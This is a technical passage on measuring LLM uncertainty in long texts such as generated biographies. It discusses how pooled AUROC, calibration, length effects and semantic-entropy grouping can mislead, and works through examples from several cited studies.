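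Looser labels also cause problems. With a "partly supported" category, annotators have to decide how much support counts as partial, which Min and colleagues warn can lower agreement. A cut-off at 80% precision puts texts at 79% and 81% in different classes, but texts at 81% and 100% in the same one.

### How often true and false claims mix

In the 2023 annotations by Min and colleagues, average factual precision was 42.5% for InstructGPT, 58.3% for ChatGPT and 71.5% for PerplexityAI, which uses a search engine. These averages don't prove that individual biographies are mixed, since some could be entirely true and others entirely false. Better evidence comes from ChatGPT's sentences, which contained 4.4 claims on average and combined supported and unsupported claims in 40% of cases.

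At ChatGPT's precision, nearly 90% of sentences with that many claims would be mixed if errors were independent. Some of the gap must come from differences between people and between sentences, but errors probably also cluster. For example, a model that gets someone's profession wrong may go on to describe a career in the wrong field. Clustering means more texts are free of error than the table above implies.

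Yeh, Kamachee and colleagues (2025), in *Can Your Uncertainty Scores Detect Hallucinated Entity?*, traced these errors to particular words. They took the 157 biographies left after excluding ChatGPT's refusals, used GPT-4o to map the claim labels back onto the text, and checked the results by hand. For example, in the sentence "He was born on March 9, 1941, in Ramos ...", the date is true and the place is false. The resulting dataset, HalluEntity, has 18,785 labelled units averaging 1.63 words, and 15% of the units are false. The share of false units is below 10% in 54 biographies, between 10% and 20% in 59, and higher in 44.

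The 15% isn't comparable to the error rate for claims, because HalluEntity counts neutral words such as "he" and "on" as true. The share of false words is 34% among nouns and 36% among numbers. HalluEntity uses the same 2023 ChatGPT biographies, so it shows where the errors were but not whether newer models still mix true and false claims.

Tests by Bouchard and colleagues on models from 2024 and 2025 suggest that many wrong sentences also contain correct claims. Depending on the model, 65% to 79% of the claims in the biographies were correct, but only 35% to 53% of the sentences were. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, 28% of claims and 54% of sentences were wrong. If all sentences had about the same number of claims, the wrong sentences contained about 54% of the claims. Only 28% of claims were wrong, so roughly half the claims in those sentences must have been right. Across the five models, the same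 calculation gives 46% to 56%. The estimate is rough because the researchers removed subjective claims before grading claims but graded every sentence, so a sentence of unsupported praise could count as wrong without containing a false claim.

### Two biographies and one AUROC

Mixed texts also make published results harder to interpret. In the earlier example of two ten-claim biographies, a score that only ranked the texts reached an AUROC of 0.71 over all the claims. Counting pairs in a larger example shows why. Suppose biography A has 18 true claims out of 20 and biography B has 12 out of 20. A response-level score gives A an uncertainty of 0.1 and B an uncertainty of 0.4, which is the correct order. If every claim receives its text's score, AUROC over all 40 claims compares each of the 10 false claims with each of the 30 true ones. That makes 300 pairs, and a tie counts as half a correct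 pair.

| False claim from | True claim from | Pairs | Which claim has the higher score | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | A | 144 | False claim | 144 |
| A | A | 36 | Tie | 18 |
| B | B | 96 | Tie | 48 |
| A | B | 24 | True claim | 0 |
| Total | | 300 | | 210 |

The pooled AUROC is 210/300, or 0.70, but the AUROC within each biography is 0.5. The copied score also gets a PRR of about 0.48, because dropping B's claims first improves the average accuracy of the remaining claims, even though the score has no information about which claims within a biography are false.

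Pooling can also make a good method look poor. Suppose a method scores A's true claims 0.6 and its false claims 0.9, and B's true claims 0.1 and its false claims 0.5. It separates true from false claims perfectly within each biography, but the pooled AUROC is only 0.52 because B's false claims score below A's true ones.

Adding more biographies makes the pooled figure even less informative about individual texts, because a smaller share of the pairs come from the same text. That share falls from 44% (132 of 300) with two biographies to less than 0.2% with 250 like A and 250 like B.

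How high can a pooled AUROC go on text ranking alone? Let $r$ and $r'$ be the shares of false claims in two texts drawn at random, and let $\mu$ be the average share. If all texts have the same number of claims, a score that ranks the texts perfectly and gives every claim in a text the same value has

$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{pooled}} = 0.5 + \frac{\mathbb{E}|r-r'|}{4\mu(1-\mu)}$$

In the example, the average difference is 0.15 (half the draws pair two texts of the same kind) and $\mu$ is 0.25, which gives 0.70 again. If error shares were spread evenly from 0 to 1, the result would be 0.83.

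That is close to some of the best published figures. *Atomic Calibration of LLMs in Long-Form Generations* (2024) scored each claim by the share of 20 sampled responses that supported it, then pooled the claims from all responses. The AUROC on biographies was 0.83 for Llama 3 8B, 0.82 for Mistral 7B and 0.84 for Qwen2 7B. On average, about half the claims in a Qwen2 biography were true. If the share of false claims were spread evenly from 0 to 1 across those biographies, a method that ranked them perfectly would reach 0.83 without separating true claims from false ones within any of them. The actual spread may well be narrower, and the method's ranking was imperfect, with a rank correlation of 0.72 with the share of true claims. The method therefore probably separates some true claims from false ones within a biography, but the pooled AUROC doesn't measure how well. Bakman and colleagues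 also pooled claims across responses when they computed PRR, so the same caution applies to their long-text results.

The fix is to compare each false claim only with true claims from the same text. In the example, this gives 66/132, or 0.5. This method excludes texts with no false claims or no true ones. A text with only one or two false claims gives a noisy result, so the test needs many texts.

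HalluEntity shows that pooling different kinds of words can also inflate AUROC. Yeh and colleagues tested five scores based on token probabilities. With Llama 3 8B, three of them had an AUROC of 0.57, and the best, called Focus, reached 0.78. Focus gives an uncertainty score of zero to every token outside a set of keywords, including words like "on", which the dataset counts as true. Suppose 100 units consist of 50 such words, 35 true names and dates, and 15 false ones. Scoring the 50 words at 0 and everything else at 1 gives an AUROC of 0.79, even though true and false names and dates all get the same score. Yeh and colleagues found that Focus often flags accurate names.

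All five scores did poorly on the biographies with the fewest errors. When fewer than 10% of units were false, F1 (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) was around 0.2 at the best cut-off, compared with up to 0.18 for flagging every unit as false. The test also doesn't measure how well a model's uncertainty predicts errors in its own writing, because ChatGPT wrote the biographies and 17 other models supplied the probabilities.

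Calibration doesn't reveal the problem either. In the two-biography example, a method could give every claim in A a confidence of 0.9 and every claim in B a confidence of 0.6. Since 90% of the claims in A and 60% of the claims in B are true, the expected calibration error, which is the average gap between confidence and the share of true claims, is zero. But these confidences can't help find the errors within either text, because every claim in a text has the same confidence.

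The Brier score, the average squared gap between confidence and outcome, changes with the level of the test, partly for arithmetic reasons. In the example, it is 0 when the outcome is a text's factual precision and 0.165 when the outcome is the truth of each claim. *Atomic Calibration* concludes that models which look well calibrated on whole responses do worse on claims. For Llama 3 8B's biographies, the sampling method's Brier score was 0.033 on responses and 0.178 on claims, but this gap could come mostly from the change in the outcome being predicted. The expected calibration error also rose, from 0.056 to 0.100. This is better evidence for the paper's conclusion, although averaging over a text lets overconfidence about one claim cancel underconfidence about another.

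### Whether a single score is the wrong kind of object

So far the trouble could lie in how researchers test the scores. A more basic objection is that no single number could do the job, however well a method computes it. The argument has four premises:

1. A long text makes many claims, and each can be true or false separately.
2. Real texts usually contain both true and false claims.
3. An uncertainty score has a clear meaning only if it predicts something definite, and in a mixed text it could predict either whether everything is true or how much is true.
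4. Readers use texts claim by claim. To decide which claims to rely on and which to look up, they need scores that differ within a text.

A long text therefore needs a list of scores. Bakman and colleagues agree, calling a single score for a long response "impractical and undesirable". *Fact-Level Confidence Calibration and Self-Correction* (2024) makes the same argument and proposes a separate confidence for each fact. It also weights correctness by relevance to the question, since a response can contain true statements that don't help to answer it.

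The evidence for the first two premises is good. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024) discuss the third in *Calibrating Long-form Generations from Large Language Models*. They point out that 80% confidence in a long answer could mean an 80% chance that all of it is correct, or certainty that 80% of it is correct. For a text of 30 independent claims, each with a 95% chance of being true, the confidence is 21% on the first reading and 95% on the second.

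The choice of reading also affects how to combine claim scores. Bouchard and colleagues found that scoring the whole response by its lowest claim confidence, instead of the average, reduced the correlation with factual precision by 0.10 to 0.17 on average. This is unsurprising because factual precision is itself an average. The lowest confidence may still be better for someone who can't accept any error, and the researchers suggest it for high-risk uses.

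Huang and colleagues replace the single confidence with a distribution over levels of correctness. One distribution might put all its probability on a text being 75% correct, while another might split it evenly between 50% and 100%. Both have an expected correctness of 75%. Using a distribution deals with the ambiguity in the third premise, but it doesn't help with the fourth because it doesn't show which claims are wrong.

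The argument therefore depends on the fourth premise, which is true of someone reading a single biography but not of every use.

### Decisions about whole texts

A response-level score is enough when the decision is about the whole text. An editor with time to check only one of the two biographies above should choose B, which contains eight of the ten false claims. An editor who picked at random would find five on average. A response-level score is also enough for a system that must decide whether to show or withhold a text, or whether to send a question to a more expensive model.

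Huang and colleagues tested this last use. Llama 2 13B answered each question first, and the system passed the question to GPT-4 if the estimated chance that Llama's answer reached a set quality was too low. The method that generally worked best compared Llama's answer with each of several sampled responses and kept the whole distribution of similarities. For the same number of GPT-4 calls, it produced more good answers than random routing.

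A method that averaged the similarities into one number did about as badly as random routing. The set-up probably explains much of this result, which makes it weaker evidence against single scores than it looks. The researchers treated the average as a certain prediction of quality, so the estimated chance of reaching the target was always either 0 or 1, and the system could not rank answers that had the same estimate. Ranking the answers by the average itself would have been a fairer test.

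Semantic entropy calculated for whole responses supports the defence less strongly. In *Atomic Calibration*, refusing the 10% of biographies with the highest semantic entropy raised average factual precision from 0.475 to 0.485 for Llama 3 8B, from 0.403 to 0.416 for Mistral 7B and from 0.502 to 0.518 for Qwen2 7B. If every refused biography had been completely false, Llama's average would have risen to 0.528, so the actual gain was about a fifth of the possible gain. For the other two models, it was a little under a third.

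The paper reports much larger gains for a score built from claims, but at least one of them looks wrong. It reports that Mistral's average precision rises from 0.403 to 0.465 after 10% refusals. If each biography counts equally, removing 10% of them can't raise the average above 0.448.

Semantic entropy also failed when the researchers used it to choose between the three models' biographies of the same person. The chosen texts had an average precision of 0.484, which is worse than always using Qwen2. Mistral, the least accurate model, wrote 37% of them. Choosing models in the same proportions but ignoring the scores would have given about 0.46, so the scores carried some information about which texts were better, but they weren't comparable enough between models to use for this choice.

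These failures of one score don't show that response-level scores are the wrong tool for such decisions. But even when such a score works perfectly, withholding B loses 12 true claims, and showing A leaves two false ones in place. Whether that is acceptable depends on the use, particularly on how much harm a single false claim can do.

### Asking the model for one confidence

Asking the model how confident it is in the whole text lets it take everything in the text into account, but the question is still ambiguous. Suppose a model would judge 27 of a biography's 30 claims true. If it is asked whether the biography is true or false, the answer is "false" on a strict reading and "true" on a loose one. P(True) then depends on how the model interprets the question as well as on its knowledge of the subject. On the strict reading, almost every long text should get a low P(True), so good and bad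 biographies would get similar scores.

*Atomic Calibration* compares asking about a whole biography with asking about each claim and averaging the answers. The table gives the rank correlation between confidence and factual precision, where 1 is best.

| Question put to the model | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| True or false, whole text | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.34 |
| True or false, each claim | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.53 |
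| Numerical rating, whole text | 0.41 | 0.42 | 0.48 |
| Numerical rating, each claim | 0.74 | 0.55 | 0.63 |

For all three models, asking for a numerical rating of the whole text worked better than asking whether it was true or false. This would be expected if part of the problem is that neither "true" nor "false" describes a partly correct text. Huang and colleagues found the same with older models. On three sets of questions with long answers, asking repeatedly for a score from 0 to 5 instead of a true-or-false verdict raised the average correlation with answer quality from 0.14 to 0.16, from 0.17 to 0.22 and from 0.12 to 0.27. These correlations are still low, so the ambiguity of a true-or-false question can't be the only difficulty.

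Asking about each claim worked even better, but the comparison with a single question about the whole text isn't entirely fair. A biography with 30 claims gets 30 separate judgments, and averaging them reduces random error even if each one is no better than the model's judgment of the whole text. A fairer test would ask the model about the whole text 30 times, in different wordings, and average the answers.

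## Token probabilities in long text

Asking a model about each claim in a biography takes dozens of extra calls, but token probabilities need none because the model computes them as it writes. Sequence probability adds up their logarithms, and perplexity averages them. Both scores lose accuracy on long text, partly because of this adding and averaging, and partly because most tokens in a paragraph have little to do with whether its facts are right.

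### Sums, averages and one wrong year

Suppose a model writes one text of 5 tokens and another of 150, and gives every token a probability of 0.9. In a second version of each text, one token is a wrong year with a probability of 0.05.

| | 5 tokens | 150 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability, no error | 0.59 | 0.00000014 |
| Sum of log-probabilities, no error | −0.5 | −15.8 |
| Sum of log-probabilities, wrong year | −3.4 | −18.7 |
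| Average log-probability, no error | −0.105 | −0.105 |
| Average log-probability, wrong year | −0.683 | −0.125 |

The sum of the log-probabilities falls from −0.5 to −15.8 as the text gets longer, even though the token probabilities stay the same, so it is a poor way to compare texts of different lengths. The wrong year lowers the sum by 2.89, but about 27 extra tokens with probability 0.9 lower it just as much. A correct biography can therefore appear more uncertain than an incorrect one just because it is a sentence or two longer.

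Scores that use the probability itself, rather than its logarithm, have a worse problem. Lau, Dao and colleagues (2026), in *UMPIRE*, propose a score for models that handle images, audio and video as well as text. One part of it is the average of $1 - P(y \mid x)$ over the sampled responses. If each token has a probability of 0.9, this term is 0.41 for a 5-token answer and 0.9999999 for a 150-token one. Raising the probability to 0.95 per token still leaves the 150-token value above 0.999, so the term barely separates confident long texts from doubtful ones. The researchers suggest length-normalized variants for long outputs.

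Averaging removes the drift with length, but it also removes most of the evidence of the error, an effect called dilution. The wrong year changes the average by 0.58 in the 5-token answer but by only 0.02 in the 150-token one.

A shift of 0.02 is noticeable only if it is large compared with the average's other variation. Suppose the log-probabilities of ordinary tokens vary independently with a standard deviation of 0.5. Their average then has a standard deviation of 0.22 over 5 tokens and 0.04 over 150. If the averages follow a normal distribution, a text with the wrong year looks more uncertain than an error-free text of the same length 97% of the time at 5 tokens and 63% of the time at 150. Using the sum instead doesn't help, because sums and averages rank texts of equal length the same way.

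Dilution hides a single error, but it shouldn't hide the difference between a good biography and a bad one. If one 150-token text has two such wrong tokens and another has eight, their averages differ by 0.12, and the worse text looks more uncertain 98% of the time. On the long texts that Agnimo and colleagues tested, however, both scores were only slightly better than guessing. Differences in length can't explain this, because most of those texts ran up to the length limit.

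### Wording, order and choice of fact

The example is too kind to these scores because it assumes that only a wrong fact gets a low probability. In ordinary prose, many tokens have low probabilities because there were several good ways to continue. Take the sentence "Rembrandt finished *The Night Watch* in 1642 for a militia company in Amsterdam", with made-up but plausible probabilities for six of its tokens:

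| Token | Probability | Likely alternatives | What the choice settles |
|---|---|---|---|
| finished | 0.05 | painted, completed | Wording |
| in (before "1642") | 0.50 | for | Order |
| 1642 | 0.90 | 1640, 1639 | Fact |
| militia | 0.30 | civic, guard | Wording |
| in (before "Amsterdam") | 0.20 | led, a full stop | Which fact comes next |
| Amsterdam | 0.95 | Haarlem, Leiden | Fact |

The negative log-probabilities of these six tokens add up to 6.66. The year and the city contribute 0.16 of that, or about 2%. If the model had chosen "painted", with a probability of 0.80, the total would have been 2.77 lower. If it had written "1639", with a probability of 0.05, the total would have been 2.89 higher. An unusual verb therefore raises the total almost as much as a false date does.

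A single token can also determine both the kind of detail that comes next and the detail itself. After "in", the model might continue with a year or a place. Suppose it gives a probability of 0.50 to "1642", 0.05 to all other years combined and 0.45 to "Amsterdam". The 0.50 looks like doubt about the year, but "1642" has 0.91 of the probability assigned to years.

The choice of which fact comes next may even push the score in the wrong direction. A model that knows a great deal about someone has many true things to say next, and each gets a small share of the probability. (Sampled responses can differ for the same reason, which causes trouble for methods that compare them.)

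In the earlier calculation, free choices of this kind increase the variation between ordinary tokens. Doubling the standard deviation from 0.5 to 1 reduces the 98% to 84%, which is still good because independent variation mostly averages out over 150 tokens. But some of the variation isn't independent. A biography in an unusual style, or about a person with a varied career, may have more low-probability tokens throughout, and a longer text doesn't average this out.

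*Learned Hallucination Detection in Black-Box LLMs using Token-level Entropy Production Rate* (Moslonka, Garnier and colleagues, 2025) describes a detector that uses token entropies. It sometimes raised false alarms over uncertainty about style or sentence structure when the facts were not in doubt, more often at the beginning of an answer. The study tested fairly short answers. A biography has many more sentence openings, where the same uncertainty could cause more false alarms.

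### Taking out the effect of length

In *UNCERTAINTY-LINE*, Vashurin, Goloburda and colleagues (2025) measured how common uncertainty scores change with output length and proposed a correction. They used eight sets of translations into English, one-sentence summaries of BBC articles (XSum) and school mathematics problems (GSM8K), with 2,000 examples from each. They tested Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, both from 2024, and used EuroLLM 9B for translation only.

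The slopes in the table come from straight lines fitted to the uncertainty score as a function of output length, after rescaling both. Each combination of model, task and score has its own line. A positive slope means that longer outputs look more uncertain. The table also gives the average gain in PRR from the correction. For translation, the gains are ranges over three automatic measures of translation quality. For summaries and mathematics, the two slopes are for Llama and Gemma, in that order.

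| Score | Translation: slopes | Gain | Summaries: slopes | Gain | Mathematics: slopes | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability | 0.20 to 0.63 | 0.09 to 0.18 | 0.14, 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.42, 0.32 | 0.00 |
| Predictive entropy | 0.16 to 0.59 | 0.07 to 0.16 | 0.04, 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.27, 0.27 | 0.00 |
| Perplexity | −0.18 to 0.00 | 0.02 to 0.05 | −0.26, −0.30 | 0.01 | −0.11, −0.10 | 0.09 |
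| Mean token entropy | −0.24 to −0.06 | 0.03 to 0.08 | −0.28, −0.32 | 0.01 | −0.10, −0.09 | 0.08 |
| Length-normalized predictive entropy | −0.17 to 0.02 | 0.00 to 0.02 | −0.03, −0.04 | 0.01 | 0.10, 0.09 | 0.02 |
| Lexical similarity | −0.16 to 0.09 | 0.00 to 0.01 | 0.03, 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.22, 0.28 | 0.00 |

Summed scores rise with length, as expected. Perplexity and mean token entropy fall with length in every case, so dividing by the number of tokens overcorrects, possibly because the opening of a text is the hardest part to predict. For example, if the first token adds 3 to the sum and every later token adds 0.1, the average is 0.39 for 10 tokens and 0.20 for 30, even though the later tokens are all equally certain.

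The last two scores in the table have no consistent relationship with length. For lexical similarity, the slope is negative for all three models on both sets of translations from Russian, but mostly positive or close to zero on the other language pairs. It is clearly positive on mathematics. Scores that compare sampled responses can therefore still depend on length, but the bias is usually smaller than for a sum.

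The correction subtracts the uncertainty that an output's length predicts. With $u(y)$ for the original score and $|y|$ for the number of tokens, it is

$$\hat{u}(y) = \alpha |y| + \beta, \qquad u_{\text{corrected}}(y) = u(y) - \hat{u}(y)$$

The values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ come from a regression on earlier outputs for the same task, and this step needs no labels. In the example with tokens at 0.9, $\alpha$ would be 0.105 and $\beta$ would be 0. Both error-free texts would then get a corrected score of 0, and both texts with a wrong year would get 2.89.

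This correction removes the bias but leaves dilution as bad as before. Random variation in a sum grows with the square root of length. With a standard deviation of 0.5 per token, the sum has a standard deviation of 1.1 over 5 tokens and 6.1 over 150, so a shift of 2.89 stands out in the short answer but not in the long one.

### Keeping the trend that reflects quality

Sometimes longer outputs really are worse. A hard mathematics problem takes more steps, and each step is a chance to make a mistake. In the experiment by Vashurin and colleagues, accuracy on the school problems fell with length for both models. Removing every trace of length from the score would then discard real evidence. For mathematics and summaries, they therefore fitted a second line to quality, $q$, and put its trend back:

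$$\hat{q}(y) = \delta |y| + \gamma, \qquad u_{\text{corrected}}(y) = u(y) - \hat{u}(y) - \hat{q}(y)$$

Subtracting the predicted quality raises the uncertainty at lengths where outputs are usually worse. This step requires labeled examples, and uncertainty and quality must be on similar scales, since a sum of log-probabilities can reach the tens while accuracy lies between 0 and 1.

In the mathematics results, errors became more common as answers got longer, but perplexity fell, wrongly indicating less uncertainty. Correcting this trend raised PRR from 0.30 to 0.38 for Llama and from 0.25 to 0.36 for Gemma. The correction gained almost nothing for sequence probability, which already indicated more uncertainty for longer answers.

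Longer summaries tended to be slightly better, so their lower perplexity was partly justified. The highest PRR of any score stayed at 0.37 for Llama and rose from 0.35 to 0.38 for Gemma.

For translation, the researchers assumed that quality doesn't depend on length and used the simpler formula. In their results, 45 of the 72 slopes of quality against length have a p-value below 0.05, although they say that most of the trends were not statistically significant. The slopes are small, with none steeper than 0.18 in either direction, but they may sometimes matter. When quality on Finnish was measured with XCOMET, it rose with length for all three models, and the correction reduced the PRR of mean token entropy for all three, for example from 0.45 to 0.42 for EuroLLM. But XCOMET scores also rose with length on the 2019 Russian set, where the correction helped, so a neglected quality trend can't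 fully explain the drop on Finnish.

The overall gains on translation are still substantial. With quality measured by COMET, another metric, the correction raised the PRR of sequence probability from 0.19 to 0.47 on Llama's translations from Finnish. It also raised the PRR of mean token entropy from 0.44 to 0.58 on Czech.

It is unclear how much of this would carry over to biographies, since most of the outputs were single sentences and only the mathematics solutions regularly ran to several. Correcting a score for biographies would require knowing how the model's factual precision changes with length, which means checking the claims in a sample of its biographies. The correction also assumes a straight line. A cubic curve did about as well as a line on Llama's translations, but the researchers warn that a line may not suit dialogue or multi-step reasoning.

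### When length itself predicts errors

An experiment on harder mathematics shows how much the choice between a sum and an average can matter. *TokUR* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2025, a different group from the one behind Luq) makes small random changes to a model's attention weights, which control how the model draws on earlier tokens. At each step, it averages the next-token probabilities of the altered copies and computes the entropy of the result. It then sums these entropies over the whole response, without dividing by length.

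The researchers compared several scores with and without length normalization. Self-Certainty and DeepConf both measure confidence, the first by how far each next-token distribution is from uniform and the second by the log-probabilities of the most likely tokens. The table gives AUROC for solutions by Llama 3.2 1B, a small model from 2024, first with normalization and then without. MATH500 and DeepScaleR contain harder problems than GSM8K.

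| Score | MATH500 | GSM8K | DeepScaleR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability | 0.55 / 0.79 | 0.69 / 0.74 | 0.54 / 0.83 |
| TokUR | 0.57 / 0.81 | 0.71 / 0.75 | 0.56 / 0.84 |
| Self-Certainty | 0.71 / 0.24 | 0.73 / 0.34 | 0.72 / 0.21 |
| DeepConf | 0.72 / 0.26 | 0.76 / 0.39 | 0.72 / 0.24 |
| Length alone | 0.76 | 0.66 | 0.79 |

Normalization lowers the AUROC of the first two scores and raises that of the next two. Zhang and colleagues conclude that its effect depends heavily on the method, but the last row suggests a simpler explanation. Long solutions were more often wrong, so treating every long solution as uncertain gave an AUROC of 0.76 on MATH500. Without normalization, both kinds of score grow with length. This helps a sum of uncertainties, but it makes a sum of confidences rate the longest solutions as the most reliable. The AUROC of unnormalized Self-Certainty is almost exactly one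 minus that of length on all three sets, as it would be if the score measured only length, in the wrong direction.

In the same results, most of TokUR's advantage over log-probability comes from not dividing by length. The paper's main comparison normalizes log-probability by length but not TokUR, and on MATH500 TokUR scores 0.81 and log-probability 0.55. Without normalization, log-probability scores 0.79, so TokUR's altered copies of the model add little.

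The biography experiment used Qwen2.5 3B, also from 2024. For each score, it kept the half of the texts rated most reliable. Average factual precision was 52.4% before selection. Selecting by average log-probability reduced it to 45.0% and selecting by mean token entropy to 41.9%, so both did worse than picking at random. Selecting by TokUR raised it to 60.4%.

Length may again explain why summing appears to work here. A sum gives shorter biographies higher confidence scores, and factual precision doesn't penalize a text for leaving things out. If the shorter biographies were also more accurate, counting tokens might have worked just as well. The paper reports a length-only baseline for mathematics but not for biographies, where it would have been more useful.

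TokUR also offers a possible way to separate choices of wording from doubtful facts. It splits the entropy at each token into the average entropy of the altered copies of the model and a remainder, which is large when the copies' predictions differ. On biographies, selecting by the remainder gave a precision of 45.3%, compared with 61.5% for selecting by the average entropy. In principle, the remainder should be the better guide to factual errors, because the copies' predictions should be similar where "painted" and "finished" are both acceptable but might differ on a date that the model barely learned. The idea may deserve a better test, because each estimate used only two altered copies, which makes the remainder noisy.

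### Looking for the most uncertain token

If averaging hides a single doubtful token, an obvious reply is to look for the highest token entropy in the text. Moslonka and colleagues build this into a trained detector. Let $s_{k,j} = -p \log_2 p$ be the contribution to the entropy at step $j$ from the $k$-th most likely token, which has probability $p$. Their unsupervised baseline adds these contributions up over the 15 most likely tokens and averages over the answer. The trained version gives each rank its own weight and adds the largest value that each rank reaches anywhere in the answer:

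$$\text{WEPR} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{j=1}^{L}\Big(\beta_0 + \sum_{k} \beta_k\, s_{k,j}\Big) + \sum_{k} \gamma_k \max_j s_{k,j}$$

The weights $\beta$ and $\gamma$ come from a logistic regression on labeled answers to TriviaQA questions. Across four models of 8 to 24 billion parameters, the average AUROC on TriviaQA rose from 0.77 for the baseline to 0.84 for the trained version. On WebQuestions, which was not used for training, it rose from 0.65 to 0.69.

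The trained version also has labels and a separate weight for each rank, so these gains don't prove that the maximum helps. HalluDetect, an earlier detector that also learns from token probabilities, averaged 0.82 on TriviaQA, so training probably accounts for much of the improvement. Training the detector with and without the maximum terms would be a fairer test of whether the maximum counters dilution.

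In *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models*, Villani, Deshpande and colleagues (2026) compared the whole distribution of token entropies in correct and incorrect answers from ten models on eight question sets. The distributions differed significantly in 72 of the 80 combinations of model and question set, and in all 80 after the difference in means was removed. The shape of the distribution therefore carries information that is lost in an average. But with so many tokens, even tiny differences are significant, and the typical difference was small, with a median gap between the means of 0.19 standard deviations.

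Their score, the Calibrated Entropy Score, combines the mean entropy $\bar{h}$ with the maximum $h_{\max}$:

$$\text{CES} = \sqrt{F_0(\bar{h}) \cdot F_0(h_{\max})}$$

Here $F_0(h)$ is the share of tokens with entropy at most $h$ in a reference set of answers. The set can contain only correct answers or, if there are no labels, all answers. The version without labels did equally well. Its AUROC, averaged over the eight question sets, was 0.665 for Llama 3 8B and 0.678 for GPT-4o-mini, compared with 0.660 and 0.674 for perplexity. Perplexity had the higher AUROC on three of the eight sets for each model.

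These tests used short answers, and Villani and colleagues leave long text as an open question. The highest token entropy in a long text tends to be high even when nothing is wrong. If token entropies were independent draws from the reference distribution, $F_0(h_{\max})$ would average 0.83 for a 5-token answer and 0.993 for a 150-token text. With this second factor so close to 1, the score would rank long texts almost exactly as mean entropy does and would again suffer from dilution.

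The paper also proves that the test's error rates shrink exponentially as the text gets longer. But the proof assumes that every token in an incorrect text comes from a different distribution from the tokens in a correct one. This might be reasonable for an invented life story, but it doesn't hold for a biography with one wrong year, where 149 of the 150 tokens are ordinary.

Looking for the worst token makes more sense within a single claim, which has few tokens. *IUQ* (Fan, Duan and Xu, 2026) used five open models, including Llama 3.3 and Gemma 3, matched each claim in a set of biographies to the tokens that expressed it, and computed several scores from those tokens alone. Perplexity scored an average of 0.620 and maximum token entropy 0.638, where higher is better. Dilution should hardly matter over so few tokens, so perplexity's low score is evidence that dilution was not the main problem.

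The same comparison includes a 2024 method called claim-conditioned probability. According to Fan and colleagues, it tries to separate factual doubt from variation in wording by picking out the tokens that carry meaning and taking account of the probabilities of their alternatives. It averaged 0.651, only slightly better than the maximum. Either the method separates the two imperfectly, or token probabilities in a biography are a weak guide to its facts even without the noise from wording.

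Another result from the same study favors the second explanation. The researchers had the model turn each claim into as many as three short questions and answer them without seeing the biography, then computed an entropy from the token probabilities of those answers. This method's score averaged 0.722 across the same five models, well above any score from the biography's own tokens. Part of the gain may come from averaging over several answers. Llama 3.3 was an exception, scoring 0.633 compared with 0.672 for maximum token entropy. For the other four models, token probabilities were more informative about a claim when the model answered a short question about it than when it wrote the claim in a biography.

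## Comparing whole answers by meaning

Methods such as semantic entropy avoid the wording problem by sampling several responses and grouping them by meaning. The grouping is easy when two responses are "Rembrandt" and "The painter was Rembrandt van Rijn". It is much harder for the biographies that Zhang and colleagues tested in 2024, which averaged 206 to 307 words and 36 to 52 claims, depending on the model. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that equivalence is "trickier to apply" to long passages, where two responses may agree on only some of their many claims.

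### Why almost every long answer forms its own group

The usual grouping rule relies on a classifier that labels each pair of responses as entailment, neutral or contradiction. In the version that *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) describes, a neutral label in either direction puts the two responses in separate groups. Two biographies therefore share a group only if every claim in each one follows from the other.

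Suppose ten sampled biographies of a famous person all cover the same 20 facts, and any two of them agree on each fact with probability 0.95. For a less famous person, the probability is 0.80. If the facts are independent, two biographies agree on all 20 with probability 0.36 for the famous person and 0.01 for the less famous one. The table extends this to other numbers of facts and adds the average entropy over ten samples. The entropy values hold if each fact has one usual version and no two departures from it match.

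| Claims per text | Full agreement, famous person | Entropy | Full agreement, less famous person | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.08 | 0.80 | 0.34 |
| 5 | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.33 | 1.28 |
| 20 | 0.36 | 1.21 | 0.01 | 2.24 |
| 50 | 0.08 | 1.98 | 0.00001 | 2.30 |

With ten samples, the entropy can't exceed ln 10, or 2.30. At 20 claims, the less famous person is already close to that maximum, though the score still separates the two people well. At 50 claims, the famous person is getting close to it too. With harder subjects, the score stops separating people well at fewer claims. At 20 claims, someone on whom the biographies agree only 60% of the time would score 2.30, hardly more than the 2.24 for 80%.

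Real biographies don't all cover the same facts, and this reduces accuracy far more. Suppose a model can correctly state 40 facts about a painter and puts a random 30 of them in each biography. The chance that two biographies contain the same 30 is about one in 850 million. All ten samples then form separate groups, and the entropy is 2.30, the same as for a model that invents everything. Taking more samples doesn't help, because even 1,000 biographies, which make about 500,000 pairs, would almost certainly include no match.

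Working sentence by sentence doesn't avoid the difficulty either. Farquhar and colleagues considered regenerating each sentence of a biography from the text before it and grouping the results by meaning. But the new sentences often covered different aspects of the person's life, such as family one time and profession the next, because the model was uncertain about which fact to give next rather than about the facts themselves. *Beyond Semantic Entropy* (2025) argues that semantic entropy becomes less effective even on one-sentence answers as they get longer, because it ignores how similar the responses are within a group and how far apart the groups are.

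The ceiling applies to the discrete version of semantic entropy, which counts samples. The version that uses token probabilities still varies when every sample is alone in its group, but in that case it is little more than an entropy over strings and has all the weaknesses of sequence probability on long text.

The results of Zhang and colleagues suggest that the classifier still put some biographies in the same group. On the three open models, semantic entropy had Pearson coefficients of −0.51 to −0.59 with factual precision, compared with −0.32 to −0.44 for entropy over strings. If every biography had formed its own group, the number of groups would have been constant and the two scores should have been nearly equal. The prompt may have helped, because it asked for birth, education, career milestones and awards, which gave the samples more in common than an open request would have. But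 few pairs of texts with around 40 claims each can really have been equivalent, so the classifier probably also grouped some biographies that differed in meaning.

Hard grouping also seems to have lost useful information. Zhang and colleagues tested a continuous version of the group count, computed from graded similarities between responses. It had a stronger Pearson correlation with factual precision than the plain count on all six models, for example −0.49 compared with −0.26 on Yi-34B-Chat.

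### Missing facts and contradicted facts

A biography can leave out a marriage without contradicting another that mentions it. Strict grouping treats the omission like a contradiction, because either one prevents entailment. The same problem occurred on a smaller scale in the BSkyB example, where "1998" and "1 October 1998" fell into different groups.

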